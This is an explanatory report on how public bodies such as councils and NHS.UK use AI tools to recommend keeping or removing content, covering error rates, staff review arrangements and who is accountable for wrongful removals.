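# Staff responsibility and fairness monitoring when public bodies moderate content with AI advice

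## How a public body decides to keep or remove content with AI advice

Public moderation means deciding whether to keep, hide or remove content that a public body hosts or holds for the public. Councils moderate consultation websites, health services moderate patient reviews, and archives and libraries moderate their collections. Some of these bodies now use AI tools that examine each item and recommend keeping or removing it. The recommendation comes before anyone has acted, and the public body can follow or reject it.

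### One comment, from submission to appeal

Marlford, an invented council, wants to cut a bus route and has opened a consultation page for residents' comments. One resident writes, "The parasites who drew up this plan have never waited for the 14 in the rain with a pushchair." The site publishes the comment and sends a copy to an AI tool. A second later, the tool returns a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the comment more closely resembles what the rules forbid.

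Marlford has set a threshold of 0.70, and the tool flags any item that scores above it. A flag is a recommendation that staff remove the item or look at it. So the comment joins a queue with the label "remove". Marlford keeps a human in the loop, which means a person must decide before the recommendation takes effect.

The next morning a communications officer checks the comment against the site's rules, which allow harsh criticism of the council but forbid abuse of identifiable people. The plan's cover page names its four authors, so the officer takes "parasites" as abuse of them and removes the comment. The site sends the resident a notice that quotes the rule, gives the officer's reason and explains how to appeal. She appeals, saying that she never saw the cover page and meant the council in general. A colleague who had no part in the first decision agrees with her and restores the comment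 eight days after it was removed.

On the colleague's reading, the tool produced a false flag by flagging an item that the rules allow, and the officer then turned it into a wrongful removal. A wrongful removal is the removal of any such item, whoever or whatever caused it. An officer spends a minute or two reading a falsely flagged item, whereas a wrongful removal denies a resident her say, in this case for eight days of a consultation.

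Workflows vary from this pattern. In *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual stages as automated analysis, human review, action and appeal. The ICO notes that some services skip human review, and that some check content before publishing it and others afterwards.

### What public bodies moderate, and how they differ from companies

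Public bodies moderate reviews and social media replies as well as consultation comments. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, receives around a hundred thousand patient reviews a year on its website. Its *Automatic Moderation of Ratings & Reviews* describes a tool that tells authors at once which rule they have broken. Its *Social media moderation policy* covers its use of X. Archives and school libraries differ because the institution chose or inherited the material. There is no moment of submission, a tool may check a whole catalogue in one batch, and a reader is more likely than the author to object to a removal.

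The rules differ too, and they often cover much more than abuse. In Polis, an open-source tool that governments have used for public discussion, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Its guidelines ask moderators to remove statements that are irrelevant, repeat an earlier point or combine several ideas. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that moderators removed 289 of 896 comments in a Polis discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. That is nearly a third of the comments, a larger share than almost any large social network removes.

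Free-expression law limits what Marlford, as a public body, may remove and on what grounds, so it cannot take down lawful speech for driving away advertisers, as a company can. Marlford will also usually have to give reasons when it decides against someone, as public bodies generally must, whereas a company's duty to explain itself depends on its own terms and any platform law that applies.

Marlford also has only one officer to moderate content, who handles press releases as well, while large platforms employ hundreds or thousands of moderators. People Powered's *Moderating a civil discussion*, a guide for hosts of public participation, advises them to publish ground rules, find moderators who speak the participants' languages and make someone responsible for checking in regularly. It also mentions a participation platform that sells moderation as an extra for 1,000 US dollars a month. A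 tool that reads everything and passes on only the doubtful content is obviously attractive to a small council.

Wrongly removing content and wrongly keeping it both do damage on a site like this. Bhatia and Sukthankar argue that wrongly rejecting a statement does more harm than wrongly accepting one, because participants can still vote against a poor statement that gets through, while few people will see a good one that moderators rejected, and its author may not come back. This argument is persuasive for dull or off-topic comments but weaker for abuse, which can drive people out before any vote takes place. Zangl, Loi and colleagues (2025), in *A multidisciplinary analysis of transparent AI-driven toxicity detection tools*, point out that toxic speech on civic platforms disproportionately affects marginalised groups and threatens the diversity of voices there.

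### How the tool arrives at a recommendation

Two kinds of software do this work. The older kind, the text classifier, learns from many thousands of past comments that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. During training, it adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its output is high for the comments labelled unacceptable and low for the rest. It scores a new comment by splitting it into words or parts of words, converting these into numbers and combining the numbers using the weights. The word "parasites" probably raised the score of the resident's comment because it appeared often in abusive training examples. The classifier had no information about Marlford's rule on identifiable people, and the council could not have added that rule without a new set of labelled examples.

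Google's Perspective API was for years the best-known classifier. Your Priorities, a platform for citizens' proposals, uses it to screen content, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers participation software. Google is now retiring the API, and platforms are turning to large language models instead (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*).

A large language model is a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. To get a recommendation from one, the moderation software combines an instruction, the written rules and the comment into a single message. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the model returns a label, a probability that the content breaks the rules, and its reasoning. The recommendation depends heavily on how the rules are worded. Under one policy in the prompts from *Evaluating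 Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), content is unsafe if sensitive expressions in it are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Under another, content is unsafe only if it gives practical guidance for doing something harmful. A furious comment about a bus could break only the first policy.

So Marlford could write its rule about identifiable people straight into the message, but the model might not apply it. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs, some of them used with pride by the groups the words once targeted. Explicit definitions of the two uses changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. An officer should not assume that a fluent explanation next to a flag shows how the model reached its decision.

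Staff also cannot read a score of 0.81 as an 81% chance that a comment breaks the rules unless someone has checked the scores against comments with known answers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu measured language models' confidence by reading off the probability that the model gave to the answer "flag" as against "do not flag", and by asking the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. All six general-purpose models in the main test were overconfident. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, only the stated figure was available, because OpenAI's interface hides the probabilities. When Hu swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag" in the question, two of the four models in that test changed from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging, or the reverse, on some benchmarks.

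Whichever software produces the score, the threshold turns it into a recommendation. If Marlford raises the threshold, the tool flags fewer comments, which means fewer false flags but more misses (comments that break the rules but are not flagged). Lowering the threshold does the opposite. No setting removes both kinds of error as long as some acceptable comments score higher than some unacceptable ones, and the bus comment shows how easily that happens. Setting the threshold is therefore a policy choice about how many wrongly flagged residents the council will accept for each piece of abuse it catches, even when a supplier made that choice by leaving the default in place.

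### Why more than half of the flags are wrong

Marlford receives 10,000 comments in a year, of which 500 break the rules. The tool correctly flags 80% of those 500, or 400, and misses the other 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 acceptable comments, or 475. The officer's queue for the year holds 875 comments, and 475 of them, or 54%, should stay up.

This surprises people, because both error rates look respectable. The reason is that acceptable comments outnumber the others by nineteen to one, so a small percentage of a large pile exceeds a large percentage of a small one. Write *b* for the share of comments that break the rules, *c* for the share of those that the tool catches and *f* for the share of acceptable comments that it falsely flags. The share of flags that are wrong is then

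*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*],

which for Marlford is 0.0475 / 0.0875, or 54%. The same quantities give the workload. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, calculates the share of posts that people must review as the catch rate times *b*, divided by the share of flags that are right. Marlford's answer is 8.75% of all comments, about 17 a week.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. Marlford's tool is right about 9,425 of 10,000 comments, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 94% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

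The share of items that break the rules matters as much as the quality of the tool. The table changes only that share and keeps Marlford's error rates. The lowest share is roughly the 0.29% of tweets that were hateful in a representative sample from one day in 2022, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The 32% is the share that moderators removed in Bowling Green, and the 50% is the even split that Hu used for testing.

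| Share of items that break the rules | Correct flags per 10,000 items | False flags | Misses | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 24 | 499 | 6 | 95% |
| 5% (Marlford) | 400 | 475 | 100 | 54% |
| 32% | 2,560 | 340 | 640 | 12% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 6% |

A council that buys a tool because only 6% of its flags were wrong on a half-and-half test set would be buying the same tool that gets 54% of its flags wrong in Marlford. The share of correct flags can fall further in practice, because error rates also get worse on ordinary content. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scored hate speech detectors on average precision, a measure of how many flags are right across all possible thresholds. The detectors averaged 87% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on a random sample of real tweets.

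Marlford's own error rates are, if anything, slightly favourable to the tool. In Hu's tests, gpt-4.1-mini, another small OpenAI model, falsely flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini falsely flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. If those rates held on Marlford's site, switching from gpt-4.1-mini to gpt-5.4-mini would catch about 27 more rule-breaking comments a year and add 380 false flags. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. Hu found that when harmful content is rare and the two errors count equally, the model that performed best of those compared missed 54% of harmful items. When a miss counts as ten times worse than a false flag, models with fewer misses perform better.

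The tool is still useful. The 2026 Twitter study found no threshold that gave both few false flags and few misses, and GPT-5.1, the only large language model tested, had the same problem. But the classifiers ranked posts well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Similarly, Marlford's officer finds 400 of the 500 bad comments by reading 875 instead of 10,000. The officer still has to read those 875, because removing them all would take down more acceptable comments than unacceptable ones. Staff who find most flags wrong may also lose patience with the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) mentions a trial on a Reddit forum in which the moderators asked the researchers to shut down their flagging model because it raised too many false flags.

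Marlford's totals leave three questions open. The first is who is responsible when the council wrongly removes a comment, since the officer, the council and the tool's supplier all contributed to the decision. The second is who settles doubtful cases, such as the bus comment, on which two competent officers disagreed. The third is how to tell whether the errors are unevenly spread. The totals would be the same whether the 475 false flags came from all over the town, mostly from one estate, or mostly from people writing in their second language. People Powered's *Best practices for platform managers using AI* recommends closely monitoring whose contributions the tool flags, which a council can do only if it records more than the number of flags.

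## Where the staff member stands in the process

Marlford's officer reads every comment that the tool flags and none of the others. Other public bodies put their staff elsewhere in the process. Where staff are placed determines which of the tool's mistakes they can correct, since they cannot correct decisions they never see.

### Four arrangements compared

When staff decide every flagged item, as in Marlford, the officer can reject all 475 false flags before any comment comes down. But the officer can do nothing about the 100 misses, because they are among the 9,125 unflagged comments that no member of staff opens. The council will not learn about these misses unless a reader complains.

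Staff can instead decide every item, with the tool's advice beside it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) divides the work this way for messages that benefit claimants send to their case managers, although its tool looks for signs that someone is at risk of harm rather than for content to moderate. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the tool screens two million messages a month, and case managers then read all of them. Only about 15 of every 100 flags are right, and the tool catches 79.7% of the messages it should flag. If case managers read only the flagged messages, they would miss about a fifth of the risky ones. Because they read every message, they still see the ones the tool missed, though perhaps later than the claimant needed.

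At a minute or two per comment, Marlford's officer spends 15 to 29 hours a year on the flagged comments, and reading all 10,000 would take 167 to 333 hours. The tool's advice may also sway an officer who sees it before forming a view (automation bias).

A council that cannot spare even the 15 hours may use review on appeal, in which the tool decides and staff hear appeals. In Marlford the tool would take down 875 comments a year, 475 of them wrongly, and nobody could stop any of those removals beforehand. If one in ten of the residents whose comments were wrongly removed appealed, the officer would restore about 48 comments and the other 427 would stay down. The council might take the small number of appeals as a sign that the tool is working well.

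During the pandemic, many commercial platforms had to rely more on algorithms to moderate content. *The use of algorithms in the content moderation process* (2021), by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, reports that platforms at a forum run by the unit acknowledged that this change led to substantially more content being wrongly identified as misinformation.

The remaining arrangement lets the tool decide except in reserved categories, which always go to a person. Marlford might reserve possible threats, for example. An officer could then stop a mistaken decision about a threat, but only if the tool had flagged the comment as a possible threat. If the tool misses one threat in five, it will decide those cases without an officer.

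| Arrangement | Who can stop a false flag before it takes effect | Who can stop a miss before it takes effect | What staff never see | What Marlford's officer would read in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide every flagged item | The officer | Nobody | Unflagged items, unless a reader reports them | 875 comments |
| Staff decide every item with advice | The officer | The officer | Nothing | 10,000 comments |
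| Tool decides, staff hear appeals | Nobody | Nobody | Removals that nobody appeals, and items the tool keeps | Appeals only |
| Tool decides except in reserved categories | The officer, in those categories only | Nobody, if the tool does not recognise the category | Everything else, including reserved items that the tool fails to recognise | Reserved items, plus any appeals |

### Patient reviews on NHS.UK

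NHS.UK, the health service's website for England, combined the last two arrangements in the table. From early 2024 until the review service closed in June 2025, a tool moderated most patient reviews, and staff handled appeals and one category reserved for them.

Human moderators used to screen every comment before publication, according to the NHS's *Manage user comments*, guidance last reviewed in 2017. In the service's early years they rejected 12% of comments, or 9,300 against more than 68,000 published, according to Digital Health, a health technology news site. Immediately before the tool arrived, the moderators worked for an outside company on a fixed-term contract. A notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2019), put the likely value of a moderation contract at £432,000 over three years. At about 100,000 reviews a year, that is £1.44 a review.

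In the automated system, the website sent each new review to a small web application that held the rules. The application checked the simpler rules itself and used separate machine learning models for harder ones, such as whether the review raised a safeguarding concern (a sign that someone might be in danger). It then combined the results into one response to the website. The site published reviews that passed. When a review failed, the site immediately showed the patient which rule it had broken and, in most cases, invited them to edit and resubmit it. NHS England says this cut the average moderation time from days to seconds.

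The next step depended on the rule, as Care Opinion, an independent non-profit service that also collects patients' stories, explained to its users. Swearing, web links, text entirely in capitals, and names or descriptions of staff all led to a request to edit. The system rejected stories that were not about a specific experience of care, and advised anyone alleging negligence or a crime to make a formal complaint. Safeguarding concerns went to a human moderator.

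UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, reports that patients could also appeal the tool's decision, and a human moderator would then check the content. NHS England describes this as having a "human-in-the-loop". In this report's terms it was review on appeal, because the refusal had already taken effect and a person looked at the content only if the patient objected. Safeguarding was the only category in which a person became involved without an appeal.

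Even that safeguard was narrower than the old one. When moderators read every comment, they could notice a suicidal patient whatever words the patient used. The 2017 guidance told them to email the person and, if a life seemed at risk, to contact the patient's clinicians or the police. Under the new system, this help depended first on a model recognising the concern.

Asking a patient to edit a review is often kinder than rejecting it. Someone who has typed a phone number by mistake can delete it and publish the review a minute later. But these requests also hide false flags. If the tool flags an acceptable sentence, the patient will probably reword it or give up rather than appeal. Staff never see the original wording, so the number of appeals would be a poor measure of how often the tool was wrong.

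#### The rule against naming staff

The rules became stricter when the tool arrived. Under the 2017 guidance, reviewers could not identify individuals "unless the identity is essential to the review". The guidance also said that moderators knew when a comment concerned a small practice, where a passing description might identify someone. Both points required judgement. The NHS's *Reviews policy* for the automated service told patients not to name staff or mention anything that might identify them. A flat ban is easier to automate, but protecting staff from public accusations is also a reason for one.

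NHS.UK's ban on naming staff covered praise as well as criticism. Care Opinion let patients name staff if they weren't criticising them, and gave this example of a story that NHS.UK would now reject: "Laura the student midwife held my hand and explained what was happening." Staff can use such thanks in their appraisals. Care Opinion had long sent its stories to NHS.UK, and it expected stories that named staff to become the largest group rejected.

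That prediction was never tested. NHS.UK asked Care Opinion to stop sending stories from 24 January 2024 until the new system was working, and in January 2025 it made the stop permanent. So the change kept out Care Opinion's stories whether or not they named anyone. For patients who wrote directly on NHS.UK, a removal under this rule was not strictly wrongful, because the rules did forbid the name. Any fault lay in the rule, which an appeal to a moderator could not fix.

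#### When it started, and how well it worked

Care Opinion announced automated moderation from 24 January 2024, but Ingle (2024), in *NHS Dental Practice Reviews to be Moderated*, wrote on 15 April that the system "has now gone live". According to Care Opinion's notice, NHS.UK wanted the pause until the new system was operational, so the changeover probably started in January, and the tool was in use by mid-April at the latest.

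Ingle also quickly found a six-day-old, one-star review of a GP practice on the site that named a member of staff. It was either a moderation error or one of the last reviews published before the switch.

A staff member cannot work out the error rate from a single review, and the public accounts of the system do not give it. NHS England says its models perform comparably to the previous moderators when expert moderators' decisions are treated as correct. Its project page gives no false-flag rate, no miss rate and no comparison between groups of patients. NHS England arranged for a record of the tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's standard format for describing such tools. UKAuthority's summary of the official description covers the appeal route and the expected benefits but includes no error or bias figures either. The DWP, by contrast, discloses in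 its record that most of its tool's flags are wrong.

The missing numbers matter because each percentage point on the false-flag rate could mean up to 1,000 patients a year wrongly told to change what they had written. Even with "comparable" overall performance, the errors could have affected different patients, for example if the contractor's staff had handled unusual English better than the models did.

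The service closed before outsiders could find out. On 2 June 2025 NHS.UK told health services that it would take reviews offline by the end of the month. Care Opinion (2025) quotes the reasons as "low engagement, limited value, security issues and lack of resources". None of these mentions the tool or its mistakes, so the closure is not evidence that automated moderation failed. Faster moderation alone, though, does not make a review service worth keeping. NHS.UK now sends patients to Care Opinion, among other places.

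### A dashboard that only suggests

The German project KOSMO placed staff much closer to the decision. *Supporting Online Discussions* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2024) describes the moderation dashboard that KOSMO built for Adhocracy+, an open-source citizen participation platform developed by the non-profit Liquid Democracy. One model picks out uncivil comments and another picks out engaging ones. The dashboard proposes both to the moderator, who decides what to do.

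Twelve moderators tried the dashboard in August and September 2021. Seven came from public administration or citizen participation processes, three were student assistants at public service news outlets, and two worked for companies that run participation in urban planning. Each moderated a reconstructed political discussion about gender equality while thinking aloud, and then answered questions. When the tool marked a comment as potentially toxic, the moderator could remove it, reply publicly to its author or reject the advice. Replying to a rude resident may improve the discussion without silencing anyone, but staff can easily overlook that option if a tool's only labels are "keep" and "remove".

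The classifier had a macro-F1 score of 65%, so the moderators saw both good and bad advice. To calculate this measure, take one class of comment, such as the toxic ones. Let *P* be the share of the tool's flags that are right and *R* the share of toxic comments that it catches. The F1 score for that class is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for toxic and acceptable comments, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Marlford's tool has *P* = 0.46 and *R* = 0.80 for comments that break the rules, which gives an F1 of 58%. Its F1 for acceptable comments is 97%, and the average is 78%. A tool that never flagged anything would get 49% on this measure. The German classifier was therefore some way short of Marlford's, although scores from different sets of comments are only roughly comparable.

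All twelve moderators welcomed a tool that recommended comments for review, and all of them wanted to make the final decision themselves. They disagreed sharply about whether the tool they had all used was any good. After seeing three recommendations that seemed wrong, one moderator stopped paying attention to the tool and went back to reading everything, which in effect changed the arrangement without anyone in charge deciding to. Most moderators supplemented the recommendation by looking at whether other participants had reported the comment, asking colleagues or checking the organisation's guidelines.

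The moderators most wanted to know why the tool had picked a comment. Some wanted to compare its reasons with their own, some wanted to give the comment's author an explanation, and others hoped to get through long comments faster. The researchers showed them two possible additions to the tool. One highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, and the other was a button for giving feedback on whether they agreed with the tool. Five preferred the highlighting, four preferred the button, and three wanted both or thought each needed the other.

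The word highlighting and the feedback button both have drawbacks. One moderator admitted that, with the important words highlighted, a long comment would in practice be blocked without being read properly. Most of the twelve moderators already believed, wrongly, that the tool is just a list of forbidden words, and highlighting encourages that belief. Another drawback, pointed out by one moderator, is that colleagues with different standards would give the tool contradictory feedback. Four of the twelve did not realise that the button was for feedback.

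A simulation with twelve people can show what moderators notice and want, but not how often they would decide correctly. The unanimous welcome also deserves somewhat less weight because the participants came from institutions that had already expressed interest in testing the software.

Later work on adhocracy+ moved away from removing comments. Behrendt and colleagues added one module that shows participants a comment opposed to their own view and invites a reply. Another scores each comment from 0 to 5 on qualities such as giving reasons and proposing solutions, then puts the three best at the top of the page. They planned an experiment to randomly assign small groups to one module, the other or neither, but had not yet run it. Neither module removes comments, but the ranking takes effect without a moderator's decision, and a comment at the bottom of a long page may have few readers. A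 council that requires a person to decide every removal could easily adopt automatic ranking without noticing that it had not required the same for ranking.

### What changed at a news site

The best available before-and-after comparison of what people could read comes from a newspaper, as neither the NHS project nor the German one offers one. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) examines the New York Times, whose moderators used to read every comment before publication. In June 2017 the newspaper introduced a model, trained on those moderators' past decisions, that estimates the probability that they would reject each new comment. Moderators see the comments as dots arranged by this probability and read a sample from different parts of the range. This is a further variation on the four arrangements, in which staff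 check how the tool performs at various scores instead of reading each item.

Rajadesingan picked twelve months at random from the three years before the trial period and matched each with the same month four years later, so both sets fell at the same points in the US election cycle. The sample contained 79,824 articles and about 3.6 million comments.

The newspaper opened far more articles to comments after the change. On contentious social issues such as abortion and gun rights, the estimated share of articles with a comment section rose from 11.9% to 26.9%. On other subjects it rose from 8.8% to 24.8%, a proportionally larger increase. Some of the biggest gains were in sections like crosswords and property. Readers who commented did so on about 17% more articles a month, but the increase came mainly from people who already commented often.

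To see whether standards had slipped, Rajadesingan ran classifiers over 120,000 published comments on social issues. The share judged likely to be rejected was 27.3% before and 26.9% after. Across nine measures, the largest change was 1.17 percentage points, which Rajadesingan considers too small to matter in practice. The share of toxic comments changed by less than that, but its rise from 1.89% to 2.87% is a relative increase of about half. However, the toxicity classifier disagreed with human readers on 13% of a validation sample, so a one-point difference could be an artefact.

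These results are consistent with a tool letting a small team host more discussion at roughly the same quality, but they do not establish it. The New York Times gained many subscribers over the same period, US politics changed, and there was no comparison site that had kept its old process. More importantly for a public body, the data include only published comments, so every figure above could be the same even if the new process wrongly rejected twice as many readers as the old one. A council that judged its tool by the comments on its consultation page would also miss wrongful rejections.

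### Whether an item stays up while it waits

Under any of the four arrangements, the site can either leave a flagged item visible or hide it until someone decides.

Marlford leaves flagged comments up, so the comment about the 14 bus stayed on the page overnight. Suppose the council changed one setting so that the site hid each comment as soon as the tool flagged it. The resident's comment would have disappeared within a second because it scored 0.81. The officer would still have the same queue and powers, and the council could still say that a person makes every decision.

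Hiding a comment before the officer reviews it therefore makes the tool's flag a temporary removal. The officer can then only end the removal or make it permanent, and is no longer a human in the loop. Each of the 475 false flags would wrongly remove a comment until an officer reviewed it.

The harm from a false flag depends on how long the comment stays hidden before an officer reviews it. Marlford's tool produces about nine false flags a week. If the officer reads the queue each morning, most of those comments are hidden for less than a day. If the officer takes a fortnight's leave and nobody covers, about 18 acceptable comments are hidden, some of them for two weeks. If the consultation closes during that time, restoring them afterwards achieves very little. On Polis, a statement also collects no votes while it is hidden.

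Leaving comments visible also causes harm. Marlford gets about eight correct flags a week, and the abusive comments stay on the page until the officer gets to them. A night's delay is tolerable for most insults, but if a comment gives out someone's home address, all the damage may be done by morning.

NHS.UK published reviews only after they had passed the checks, so a review waiting for a moderator was not visible. Under the site's policy, anyone could also select "Report as unsuitable" on a published review, which took it down until moderators decided whether to reinstate it. According to Ingle, the NHS team asked practices to help by reporting reviews that broke the rules. Moderators would not remove a review just because a practice disputed the facts, but a practice could still temporarily hide a review it disliked by reporting it. The policy promised only that moderators would look at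 reported reviews as soon as possible.

Positive reviews could be removed in the same way. When the site was called NHS Choices, it took down a Somerset patient's review praising the kindness of her surgery's staff, after a flag suggested that a staff member might have written it. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that the site had removed almost 200 reviews that year on similar suspicions. That was only 0.25% of the 80,000 posted, and some of the suspicions may well have been right. But the patient had to defend her review after the site had removed it.

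A public body can make different choices for different kinds of comment. Marlford could hide possible threats and private addresses immediately, because a few hours of visibility may do lasting harm, and leave all other flagged comments up until the officer has read them. If it hides more than that, it can set a time limit, so that an ordinary comment reappears after two working days unless someone has decided to remove it.

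## Why responsibility stays with the agency and its staff

Several people contributed to removing the comment about the 14 bus. The supplier trained the tool, a senior official at Marlford approved it, a manager set the threshold at 0.70, and the communications officer read "parasites" as abuse of named people. If the resident asks who was responsible, each of them can point to the other three. This is partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not in the others.

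### Four meanings of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these meanings with a scheme taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The broadest meaning is having caused the outcome. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The manager's threshold meets this test, because with a threshold of 0.85 the tool would not have flagged the comment and the officer would never have read it. The officer's decision and the tool's score also meet it, but meeting the test does not imply blame. NHS England has advised people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it suggests blame, but Porter and colleagues think investigators can use it safely if they remember that causing harm is only one condition of being at fault.

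Being responsible can also mean having a task. The officer's task is to apply the site's rules, and the manager's is to set the threshold. Porter and colleagues say that whoever assigns a task should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the person can achieve it, and avoid conflicts with the person's other duties. If an officer must check every flag carefully and also get the day's press releases out by noon, the task may be badly assigned.

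Being liable means a court can impose a punishment or order compensation. In a negligence claim in England or the United States, for instance, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Wrongly removing a comment would not usually support such a claim.

Being answerable is the kind of responsibility that matters most for public moderation. Porter and colleagues treat it as part of moral responsibility. It is reasonable to ask people for their reasons if they caused something, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. But a public body may have to answer for removing content even when no individual deserves blame.

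### Answering to someone

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a single superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These include formal punishments, bad publicity, and the forum blocking or changing the decision. Consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes any.

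On this definition, publishing its yearly removal figures would not make Marlford accountable, because publication alone gives nobody the power to question them. The notice to the resident is a start, since it gives the officer's reason, and the appeal adds someone who can judge that reason and reverse the decision. But a colleague in the same building is a fairly weak forum, so residents may also need councillors, an ombudsman or a court. These forums apply different standards, so an auditor might be satisfied that the officer clears the queue every morning while an ombudsman finds the reasons for removal inadequate.

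### The argument in five steps

The case for keeping responsibility with people and institutions runs as follows:

1. When a public body removes a person's contribution, it exercises public power.
2. Whoever exercises public power must justify it to the people it affects.
3. Only an agent that can give reasons and bear consequences can do that.
4. An AI tool cannot.
5. So the justification must come from the agency and the officials it authorises.

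Taking down a resident's comment about the bus is an exercise of power, even though Marlford owns the page and the resident can still complain on Facebook. The council is consulting to decide about the route, and a Facebook post does not enter the consultation. The resident has no other consultation to go to. The case for calling removal an exercise of power is weaker when a public body removes material it wrote itself, such as an old news article, because no contributor loses a say. Readers still lose something, and the body then answers mainly to elected representatives and the public at large.

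Under Bovens's definition, Marlford must be ready to explain each removal, and someone must be able to press it for answers. This is less demanding than justifying itself to everyone whose comment it takes down, which might seem impossible for a small council, because most residents will never ask.

A language model can now write a competent paragraph on why a comment breaks a rule, so the claim that a tool cannot give reasons needs more care than it once did. Chance and Chang's tests on slurs suggest that such a paragraph may not reflect what produced the recommendation. Even if later models fix that, the resident cannot make a model bear consequences. Marlford can retrain the tool or switch it off, but those are changes the council makes to its own equipment, and it would have to explain them too. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does,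 and that no legal system treats one as a legal person. Other philosophers appeal instead to consciousness or understanding, and a reader who expects machines to acquire these may think the claim will stop being true.

The conclusion would probably hold even then. Suppose Marlford hired a moderation company. The company's staff could give reasons and lose their jobs, but residents could still demand an answer from Marlford, because the company would be using the council's power.

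### The responsibility gap

A more radical objection is that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer's instructions specify how a machine will behave, and an operator who relies on them takes over control and responsibility. If someone using a candle normally burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

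Machines that learn do not fit this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and neither could the operator. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, and that society must find a new way to deal with such cases.

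In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers whether a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias objects that the machine is meant for places without an expert, and that nobody would need it if an expert were always available. Marlford is a counterexample. Its officer decides on every flagged comment, and the tool is still worth having because it saves so much reading. So there is no responsibility gap for the comments the officer removes, provided the review is a real decision.

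This does not cover the 100 misses, and it would not cover any removal on a site where the tool acts alone. In another footnote, Matthias says that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help to assign responsibility. That is fair for a single error, but it does not extend to the decision to use the machine. Marlford can predict that the tool will flag about 475 acceptable comments a year, though not which ones. A manager who knows this and keeps the threshold at 0.70 has accepted those errors. Thompson (2017) says in *Designing Responsibility* that officials are responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

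Some of the responsibility gap remains, because when a well-tested tool makes one bizarre mistake, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The council must still explain what happened and put the comment back, and it can do both without blaming anyone.

### Too many hands

Matthias worries that nobody had enough control, but in a large organisation the difficulty may be that many people each had a little. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, and Bovens both call this the problem of many hands. Many people work on a policy, staff follow practices set by people who left years ago, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what.

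*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes two common responses to government failures that work badly. In the first, the person at the top announces that they "take responsibility", but usually faces few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible stops. In the second, the public holds only the organisation responsible, which either makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all.

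Thompson also rejects some familiar excuses. Marlford's officer cannot avoid responsibility by saying that any other officer would have removed the bus comment, because every officer could say the same and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, so a manager who never counted the false flags cannot be excused for not knowing how many there were. "I had no choice" usually means that the available choices were unpleasant, so an investigator should ask what they were.

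Responsibility is also easier to assign when the failure is described narrowly. Somebody at Marlford set the threshold and somebody decided how long the officer has for each comment, and they can answer for those decisions, though nobody could plausibly answer for "the suppression of debate". Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reporting that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it. Anyone redesigning the agencies could not tell from this which jobs to change. A council makes the same mistake when it regrets that "a comment was removed in error" without saying who made the error.

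An organisation sometimes does more harm than the faults of its individual members can explain. For such cases, Thompson proposes naming particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, the public will know whom to blame if the harm recurs. Thompson wants a new post for this work because overseers need independence as well as knowledge, and the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. A council with only one moderating officer is unlikely to create a new post, but it could ask its auditor or a neighbouring council to review its moderation arrangements once a year.

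### The nearest worker takes the blame

Looking for individuals also risks blaming whoever handled the decision last, because that person is the easiest to find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such workers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, however, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

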